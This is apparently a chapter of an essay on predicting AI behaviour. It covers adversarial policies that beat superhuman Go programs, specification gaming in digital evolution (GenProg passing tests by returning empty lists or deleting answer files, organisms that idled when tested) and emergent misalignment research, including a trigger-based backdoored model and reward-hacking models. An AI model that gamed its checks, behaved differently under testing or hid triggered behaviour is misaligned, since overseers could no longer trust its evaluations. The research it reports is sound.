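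### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the principle into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
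4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

The third step fails if the predictor has a copy of the system. A chess player who secretly consults Stockfish on a phone can make Stockfish's moves, but that does not make him a great player. Arbital's version avoids this by limiting the principle to predictions made "without machine aid". Extra time causes a similar difficulty. A reader commenting below the Arbital article points out that a person could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and asks whether Deep Blue is better at chess or only faster. The proof works only if "as smart" means able to reach the same decisions unaided and in about the same time.

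The second step needs predictions for every situation that might arise. A beginner can predict a program's move when it is in check and has only one legal reply. Someone with a copy of the program's opening book can predict its first ten moves. Neither could beat a good player this way, because the game would soon reach a position that their knowledge doesn't cover.

The proof also doesn't establish how often the predictor must fail. It shows only that the predictor gets at least one decision wrong, which is consistent with being right 99 times in 100. Yampolskiy accepts this, claiming only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a smarter system's specific actions. He writes that people may still do better than chance by statistical analysis or foresee the overall outcome. He also quotes people who are more hopeful. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics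 would still rule out some futures, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing superintelligent agents would be partly predictable because they would act in economically rational ways.

Predicting a property of an action can be much easier than predicting the action. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained networks to estimate how good a move is. The networks were trained only on legal moves, so their estimates for illegal ones were meaningless. If allowed to choose among all 1,968 moves that the notation could express, one of these networks would have picked a legal move in only 0.5 per cent of ordinary positions. But the surrounding program considered only legal moves, so anyone who had read that part of the code could be certain that the next move would be legal, even with no idea which move it would be.

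Yampolskiy therefore goes further than his proof allows when he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Safety is a property of actions, and the proof concerns only which exact actions a system takes. A chess program's designer can define "legal" in a few lines and enforce it. Whether anyone could do the same for "safe" in a system that acts in the outside world is a much harder question, but the proof doesn't address it. In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy grants that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it fully.

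A person who is weaker than a program, and has neither a copy of it nor extra time, can't name its move in every position. This narrower claim is nearly true by definition, because being stronger means finding better moves under those conditions. In practice, it still means that designers have to decide whether to release a system stronger than themselves without having a list of what it will do.

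### How often a weaker player names the move

The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained show how far partial prediction can go. The researchers took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. They trained the networks to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move alone. The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking ahead.

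The largest network, with 270 million weights, picked Stockfish's move in 69.4 per cent of positions from games played in a different month. Networks with 136 million and 9 million weights did so in 68.5 and 64.2 per cent. About 15 per cent of the test positions, mostly from openings, had also occurred in the training data, which makes the task a little easier. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports the same research's best figure as 63.5 per cent.

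The largest network predicted about seven in ten of Stockfish's moves but was a much weaker player. In a tournament among the programs, it earned a rating of 2299, against 2706 for the version of Stockfish that had produced the training data. By the Elo formula, it could expect about 9 points from 100 games between them. If each prediction were independent, the chance of predicting ten of Stockfish's moves in a row would be under 3 per cent. A single bad move can decide a game, and a chess master who looked at the networks' games found occasional tactical mistakes.

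A much weaker player can predict more than half of an engine's moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy Stockfish 16's moves. It picked Stockfish 17's first choice in 56.3 per cent of ordinary test positions and one of its top three in 79.5 per cent. Yet in very fast games on Lichess, the network was better than only 48.5 per cent of players.

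Much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with skill, because several moves in an ordinary position are often about equally good. Mészáros and colleagues checked how often Stockfish 17 chose the move that Stockfish 16 had chosen in the training data. On 100 ordinary positions, the two versions agreed 52 to 64 times, depending on how long Stockfish 17 searched, and longer searches soon stopped increasing agreement. On puzzles with only one good move, Stockfish 17 found the published solution's first move 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

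This weakens the link between unpredictability and superior skill. Stockfish 17 with a deep search is almost certainly a stronger player than the Stockfish 16 that produced the data under a short time limit, but it still failed to predict about a third of that version's moves. The largest of the DeepMind networks, trained on Stockfish 16's evaluations, predicted its choices at least about as well, despite being a far weaker player. A predictor's experience of a particular player can therefore matter as much as its strength. A grandmaster who can beat a beginner every time may also be unable to guess the beginner's next blunder, which counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

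Predictors that people can read have so far done less well. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* describes predictors that combine features of a position, each written by a language model as a short program. In its chess test, the best one picked Stockfish's top move 33.5 per cent of the time. These predictors had far less training data than the DeepMind networks, so readability alone does not explain the difference.

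In a winning position, a spectator can be nearly sure of the result and still have little idea which move the program will play next. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the estimated chances of winning into 128 equal bands, so moves that are almost certain to win all fall into the top band. In one game, the program could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a line that took five, because it rated the two as equally good. It sometimes failed to win such positions because it switched between winning plans until it drew or made a mistake. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had estimates above 99 per cent.

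### Move 37

The best-known surprise by a game-playing program came in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals usually make this kind of move closer to the edge, and some commentators suspected a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

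That figure came from a network trained on records of human games, so it describes human habits, not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move. The tree search then looked further ahead and selected the move despite the low estimate. Someone who predicted AlphaGo's play from professional practice would almost certainly have been wrong, but someone with a copy of the program and similar hardware could probably have found the move by running the search. One famous move also can't show how often strong programs surprise experts, since people tend to forget the hundreds of moves that commentators expected.

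Lee also mispredicted the outcome of the match, forecasting that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. The public evidence of AlphaGo's strength was a set of games it had won five months earlier against a much weaker professional, and AlphaGo had since improved. People have to learn which player is stronger from results, because they can't infer it from Vinge's principle. If the results are few or out of date, they may be wrong about both the moves and the winner.

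### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

A long record of good results can also mislead. KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's, and at its usual settings it is stronger than any human. Professionals have trained with it and used it to analyse games since 2019. An Elo forecast would have given an opponent that plays below amateur standard no realistic chance against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and it beat KataGo in almost every game.

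The new program, called the adversary, trained in the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When its tree search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it queried KataGo's network to predict the reply. The adversary was a weak player with a copy of part of a stronger one, which is the case that Vinge's principle leaves out. Its predictions were imperfect because they used only the network's immediate output, whereas KataGo normally searched before moving.

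A game of Go ends when both players pass. The researchers' first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

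When they trained again, against the corrected program, a new adversary found a different weakness. It also worked against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's search for each move | Games played | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two win rates are rough, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the adversary could still beat it using only 600 visits per move.

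The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's forecast is therefore as wrong as an outsider's would be, even though it is computed from the program's own weights and a long search.

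Amateurs can beat the adversary easily, because it plays badly in every other respect. They can also learn its method. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving KataGo nine free stones, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. He only needed to know one kind of position that the program would misjudge, and didn't have to predict its next move.

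Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a player of its strength should have won no games. People using the method by hand have since beaten several other leading programs.

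### Why the rating gave no warning

A rating is an average over the games used to calculate it, so it can accurately describe a program's play against ordinary opponents but fail to predict its results against an unusual one. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position appears and wins every other game, and the position appears once in 100,000 ordinary games. A rating calculated from 1,000 of those games has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a loss. But an opponent who can bring about the position in 97 games out of 100 will win those 97 games.

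The Elo formula also assumes that a single number describes each player's strength. If the expected score is treated as a probability of winning, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. These odds multiply, so if A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A must be a 100-to-1 favourite against C. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. No three ratings can fit these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

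Some researchers had expected such circles to become rare among very strong players. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not, probably because both sides of a self-play game have the same blind spot. If both sides misjudge an endangered ring of stones as safe, neither attacks it, and the results of the games never correct the mistake.

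For two-player poker, Bowling and his colleagues could calculate how much a perfect opponent would gain against their program. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for that calculation. A successful adversary proves that a program is at least that exploitable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is safe. Thousands of people had played and studied KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses.

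### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary had won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5 per cent when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

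Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had practised against many more such positions. A newly trained adversary won 65 per cent of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, at 4,096 visits per move. Another won 56 per cent against a version from May 2024, at 65,536 visits. They also found an attack that did not use rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then exploited a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched longer.

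The researchers tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. If it searched enough, the final version could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually in well over 95 per cent of games. But the next adversary won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which started from a much earlier stage of training, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder to find and less reliable, but did not rule them out.

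Their other defence tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program matched top human players at 32,768 visits, but an adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games even when the program used twice as many visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. The researchers think that self-play is a likely cause and suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, though they did not test this.

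After the repeated failures, someone who had followed the work could have predicted that each newly defended program would still misjudge some large ring of stones, and would have been right in every case Tseng and colleagues tested. Neither the researchers nor KataGo's developers could have listed the moves of the next successful attack, and the shape of the ring and the stones inside it kept changing. The prediction applies only when the opponent has trained to exploit this weakness or studied the method. Against anyone else, KataGo's rating is still a good guide to who will win.

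## Bugs and behaviour that no one programmed

Nobody has traced KataGo's misjudgement of ringed stones to a mistake in its code. The program ran as its developers had written it, and the error was in what its network had learned. Many people would call this a bug, because they use the word for almost anything a computer does that surprises or annoys them. Anyone who wants to predict or repair a system has to be more exact about what went wrong.

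### Four kinds of surprise

A chess program may surprise its viewers by giving up its queen, and the surprise can have several causes. A programmer may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the program counts a lost queen as a gain. This is a *bug* in the strict sense, because the code departs from its design. The code may instead match a design that doesn't serve its purpose, which is a *design flaw*. For example, a program meant to win games but designed to capture as many pieces as it can may take a defended pawn with its queen. If the program uses a trained network, the code and the aim can both be right while the network rates a lost position as won, which is a *misjudgement*. The sacrifice may also be a good move that wins the game ten moves later. In that case it is an unforeseen consequence of the program's rules and training, but not a fault.

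A careful reader of the code can find a bug such as a wrong sign. To find a flaw in the program's written objective, the reader has to work out what the program would do if it pursued that objective and nothing else. Reading the code won't reveal a misjudgement that comes from the weights, and a sound sacrifice in chess can usually be found only by searching through possible moves.

These distinctions depend on having some standard for what the program should do. For a sorting program, one sentence is enough: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. In chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, so a network's estimate is right or wrong even if nobody can tell which. No such standard settles whether a language model has given good advice. Suppose that a chatbot praises a bad business plan. Its developer could call this a misjudgement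 by the network. They could also call it a design flaw, if the people who rated replies during training preferred praise. A user who enjoyed the praise may not think that anything went wrong. (Formal verification is of little use here for the same reason.)

### Deep Blue's faulty move

In the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov was already winning when the program made a rook move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of the program's engineers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a different one at the last second.

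Accounts differ on what the bug was. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which made the story widely known, describes the move as a fail-safe, picked at random because the program couldn't settle on one. In an online discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt doubted that anyone would write such a routine. He accepted that there had been a bug after another participant quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by the machine's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, the program should have moved its rook to f5 but moved it to d1 instead. The same bug, which was related to how the program handled its time, had made a smaller version of the program lose a pawn in a training match. This suggests that the choice was arbitrary because of an error, rather than random by design. Hsu built the machine and his account fits Campbell's,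 so it is probably the best available.

Hsu also wrote that the bug had troubled the team for over a month, until a colleague fixed it on the night after the game. The engineers therefore had reason to expect an occasional senseless move, but they couldn't have predicted when it would come or what it would be.

TIME magazine links the random choice to a different move, one in the second game that seemed so unlike a computer's that Kasparov suspected cheating. If Hsu is right about the repair, the bug can't have caused that move. Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, also shows an ordinary reason for it. The program had ranked a queen move first, with a score of 55. When it searched one level deeper, the queen move's score fell to 32 and a bishop move scored 37, so it played the bishop move. Hyatt's own program, on a newer computer, made the same switch within half a minute.

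Campbell suggested to Foo, only as a theory, that the senseless move in the first game had led Kasparov to overrate the program and therefore to resign the second game in a position he could have drawn. An aide replied on Kasparov's behalf that this was ridiculous.

Deep Blue's engineers often mistook good moves for bugs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalls moves that looked so wrong that the team assumed a fault, then found after a long investigation that every other move was worse. Before the 1997 match, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the program daily and reported any suspicious move, including moves it had considered but not played. Sometimes the search was at fault, sometimes the evaluation function was, and sometimes Benjamin was wrong. As the programs grew stronger, strange moves became more likely to be good.

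Good play is weak evidence that a chess program's code is correct. Campbell said that chess programs did something reasonable even with the most horrendous errors in their code, because a deep search makes up for a lot. A bug that rarely changes the chosen move can therefore go unnoticed for many games.

### Faults that vanish when someone looks

Bugs that depend on timing are hard to catch because they may not recur when a programmer looks for them. Suppose that two threads of a program each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. Normally the first thread reads 5 and writes 6, then the second reads 6 and writes 7. If the second thread reads the counter before the first has written to it, both read 5 and write 6, so the program loses one addition. If a programmer adds a line to print the counter, the printing may slow one thread enough to prevent the overlap. The bug then disappears until the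 programmer deletes the line. Programmers call such a bug a *heisenbug*, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

A fault of this kind in the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, contributed to deaths in the 1980s. The machine could give a massive overdose if its operator corrected the type of treatment within about eight seconds of entering it. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, the manufacturer's engineers could not at first reproduce the fault. A hospital physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising until they could type the correction fast enough; slower testing would not have revealed it.

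Ordinary variation in a language model's replies can hide a recurring fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse replies in August and early September of that year. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests. In late August, a wrong setting began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English reply. New code for selecting tokens triggered the third fault, a compiler bug.

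Users complained from early August, but some users always complain, and a model that draws its words at random gives some bad replies even when nothing is broken. A rough calculation shows how these ordinary complaints can hide a fault. Suppose users mark 5 per cent of ordinary replies as bad, and 50 per cent of replies from the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall share of bad marks rises from 5 to 5.36 per cent. It would take nearly 15,000 rated replies for this rise to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If 16 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the share rises to 12.2 per cent, and about 40 replies are enough.

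Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

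The compiler bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that at temperature 0 the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on the batch size, what the program ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method.

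Even here, it was not obvious what counted as a bug. The December problem was the expected effect of a default setting that lets the compiler use more digits, though it had looked like a fault in the compiler. Anthropic's system failed to behave as intended while running on a compiler that was working as designed.

### Scores that miss their purpose

Researchers who evolve programs often run into design flaws. In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer copies a set of candidate designs, changes the copies at random and favours those that score best on a *fitness function*, a formula for what the researcher wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of results that surprised researchers in the field.

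In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land, scoring them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were motionless towers. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the next creatures had a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air, and scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

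GenProg repairs programs by evolving changes to them. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, their tests checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the original numbers. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the function then gave every candidate a perfect score.

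Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then changed the inputs to match normal conditions. The next survivors performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's copying speed with that of its ancestors while the experiment ran.

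Flaws like these are easy to see afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes people overestimate how predictable they were. They asked for surprising stories and chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't measure how often such things happen. But they think the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they actually selected for. A researcher who expects this gap can guard against it without knowing which loophole will turn up, for example by watching the creatures as well as checking their scores, which is how Krcah discovered that his high scores were misleading.

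### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. On move 78 of the fourth, Lee wedged a white stone into AlphaGo's territory near the centre of the board. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The program replied badly and eventually resigned. During the game Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that AlphaGo had made the mistake on move 79, when its network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

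DeepMind has reported no fault in the code. The search relied on networks that rated other moves as more likely, so it was unlikely to examine this one closely. Under the formula AlphaZero later used, with *c* set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets an exploration bonus of only about 0.03 after 100,000 simulations. Many professionals later concluded that a correct reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so the program seems to have misjudged its own options as well as Lee's.

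When Deep Blue made a bad move, its engineers could trace the move to one of the values they had assigned to about 8,000 board patterns and change that value. AlphaGo's developers had no such value to correct, so they could only train the networks further and see whether the new version made similar mistakes.

After its estimated chance of winning fell, AlphaGo made several moves that commentators found absurd. The usual explanation is that it was built to maximise the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When a program built this way is behind, its best options may be moves that work only if the opponent blunders. It can also make odd moves when it is ahead. If one move gives a 90 per cent chance of winning by twenty points and another a 95 per cent chance of winning by half a point, AlphaGo will choose the second. Spectators had sometimes mistaken such moves for errors in the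 earlier games. Someone who knew what AlphaGo was built to maximise could have predicted this style of play, even if they couldn't read the board.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents at OpenAI that learned strategies nobody had written. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders scored +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

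After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps against the shelters and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelters. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

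Agents could ride boxes because the movement command applied a force to an agent whether or not it was standing on the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it therefore moved both itself and the box. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six emergent strategies and also as an exploit of inaccuracies in the environment's design. Both descriptions are right, because the simulator departed from the physics it was meant to imitate and nobody had programmed the strategy that used this flaw.

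Someone who had noticed the movement rule could have worked out that riding a box was possible. It would have been much harder to predict that the seekers would learn to do it, and only after the hiders had taken away the ramps. The course of training also depended on settings with no obvious connection to ramps or boxes. When each adjustment used a much smaller batch of experience, the hiders never learned to remove the ramps. When the simulated worlds were less varied, fewer strategies appeared.

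In some cases from digital evolution, the bug was an ordinary programming error. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect scores. His simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, which can wrap round to zero when they grow too large, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The evolved software applied an enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero, so the landing seemed to put no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

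Ordinary use might never have revealed either bug. An engineer would have designed a braking system that used reasonable forces, and a human player would have stayed near the moves already on the board. Selection for a high score turned a harmless fault into the main cause of the program's behaviour. It can also be unclear who is responsible for such a fault. William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using a formula that physicists had supplied, and their algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, the team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it.

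### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unplanned effect of training in language models. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

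On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the trained model's replies were misaligned, according to another language model that graded them. On a broader set of questions the figure was about 6 per cent. The original model gave almost no misaligned replies. A copy trained on secure code also stayed normal, as did one trained on the same insecure code with requests that said it was for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not produce the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing the code. Another version, trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, gave misaligned replies when the trigger was present and almost none otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed it as safe.

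Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. They rated the real results as highly surprising. This is good evidence that few experts expected the effect, but it is weaker than a failed forecast because nobody had asked them beforehand what such training would do or how often.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, in models with as few as half a billion weights. In some of their models, up to 40 per cent of replies were misaligned. A version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026 gives rates of up to 50 per cent for a newer model. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on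 a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, much as GenProg's candidates did, also behaved badly in unrelated situations. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared.

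This failure is hard to classify. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the model learned what the examples taught. Nobody had specified how training on code should affect answers about philosophy or dinner parties. A company that produced such a model by accident would call it a failure, but could not point to a line of code that departed from the design.

### Whether "emergent" explains anything

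In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, an interviewer asks whether it is fair to call Deep Blue's strategies emergent intelligence. Hsu answers that a program searching a large enough space of possibilities can find things even if it has no instructions for how to look for them, and that the result looks intelligent at first glance. It isn't clear what the word "emergent" would add to this explanation.

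Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, made this into a general objection in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that calling intelligence emergent doesn't help anyone make new predictions. It only feels like an explanation, so people stop looking for a real one. On this view, calling a behaviour emergent means that its observers didn't derive it beforehand, which is a fact about them rather than about the system. Box surfing would then be emergent for the researchers it surprised, but not for a colleague who had studied the movement rule and predicted the behaviour.

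Others use the word for a property of the system that doesn't depend on the observer. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed calling a system's large-scale behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but can be derived only by simulation. Weak emergence is close to computational irreducibility and just as hard to prove for any real system. Nobody has shown, for example, that simulation was the only way to discover box surfing.

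Lehman and colleagues connect emergence with the level at which people can best understand something. In an example they borrow, a copper atom sits at the tip of a statue's nose. Physics could in principle trace its path there, but history and politics explain it much better, because people put up statues of leaders they admire and often make them of bronze. Hide-and-seek is also easier to understand at a higher level. A spectator who thinks in terms of shelters and ramps can predict that the hiders will try to remove whatever the seekers are using to get in, while someone with only a list of the network's 1.6 million weights would not know how to start making that prediction.

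The higher-level description is useful in that case, but it would be just as useful if nobody called the behaviour emergent. The same is true of emergent misalignment. Nobody could have predicted from the name that training on bad medical advice would have the same effect as training on insecure code. Researchers had reason to try it because they suspected that the model had learned something general about how to behave, and their experiments supported the suspicion.

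## What looking inside a trained network lets one predict

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain networks' behaviour this way. If they succeed, they may be able to predict things that nobody could learn from the training code or from tests that only look at outputs.

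Plausible explanations of a network are easy to produce, because it contains so many numbers that some will fit almost any explanation. A stricter test of an explanation is whether it lets someone predict something they couldn't predict before, such as the network's output for inputs that weren't used to find the explanation, or the effect of removing a particular component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could show to be false.

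### Addition on a circle

One of the fullest explanations of a trained network is for one that does a small task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do modular addition. It had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of 113: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

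There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding.

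By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number *k* determines how far round the circle each number lies from the next. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score, roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several values of *k*. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, the highest possible value.

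The clock shows why one circle is not enough. To add 10 and 3, replace 113 with 12 and use two circles, with k = 1 and k = 5, weighted equally:

| Possible answer | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With only the first circle, the correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.13, so a small error could reverse the order. With both circles, it beats the next-best answers by 1. With 113 numbers, the neighbours' scores would be even closer to the correct answer's, at 0.998 for a single circle with k = 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

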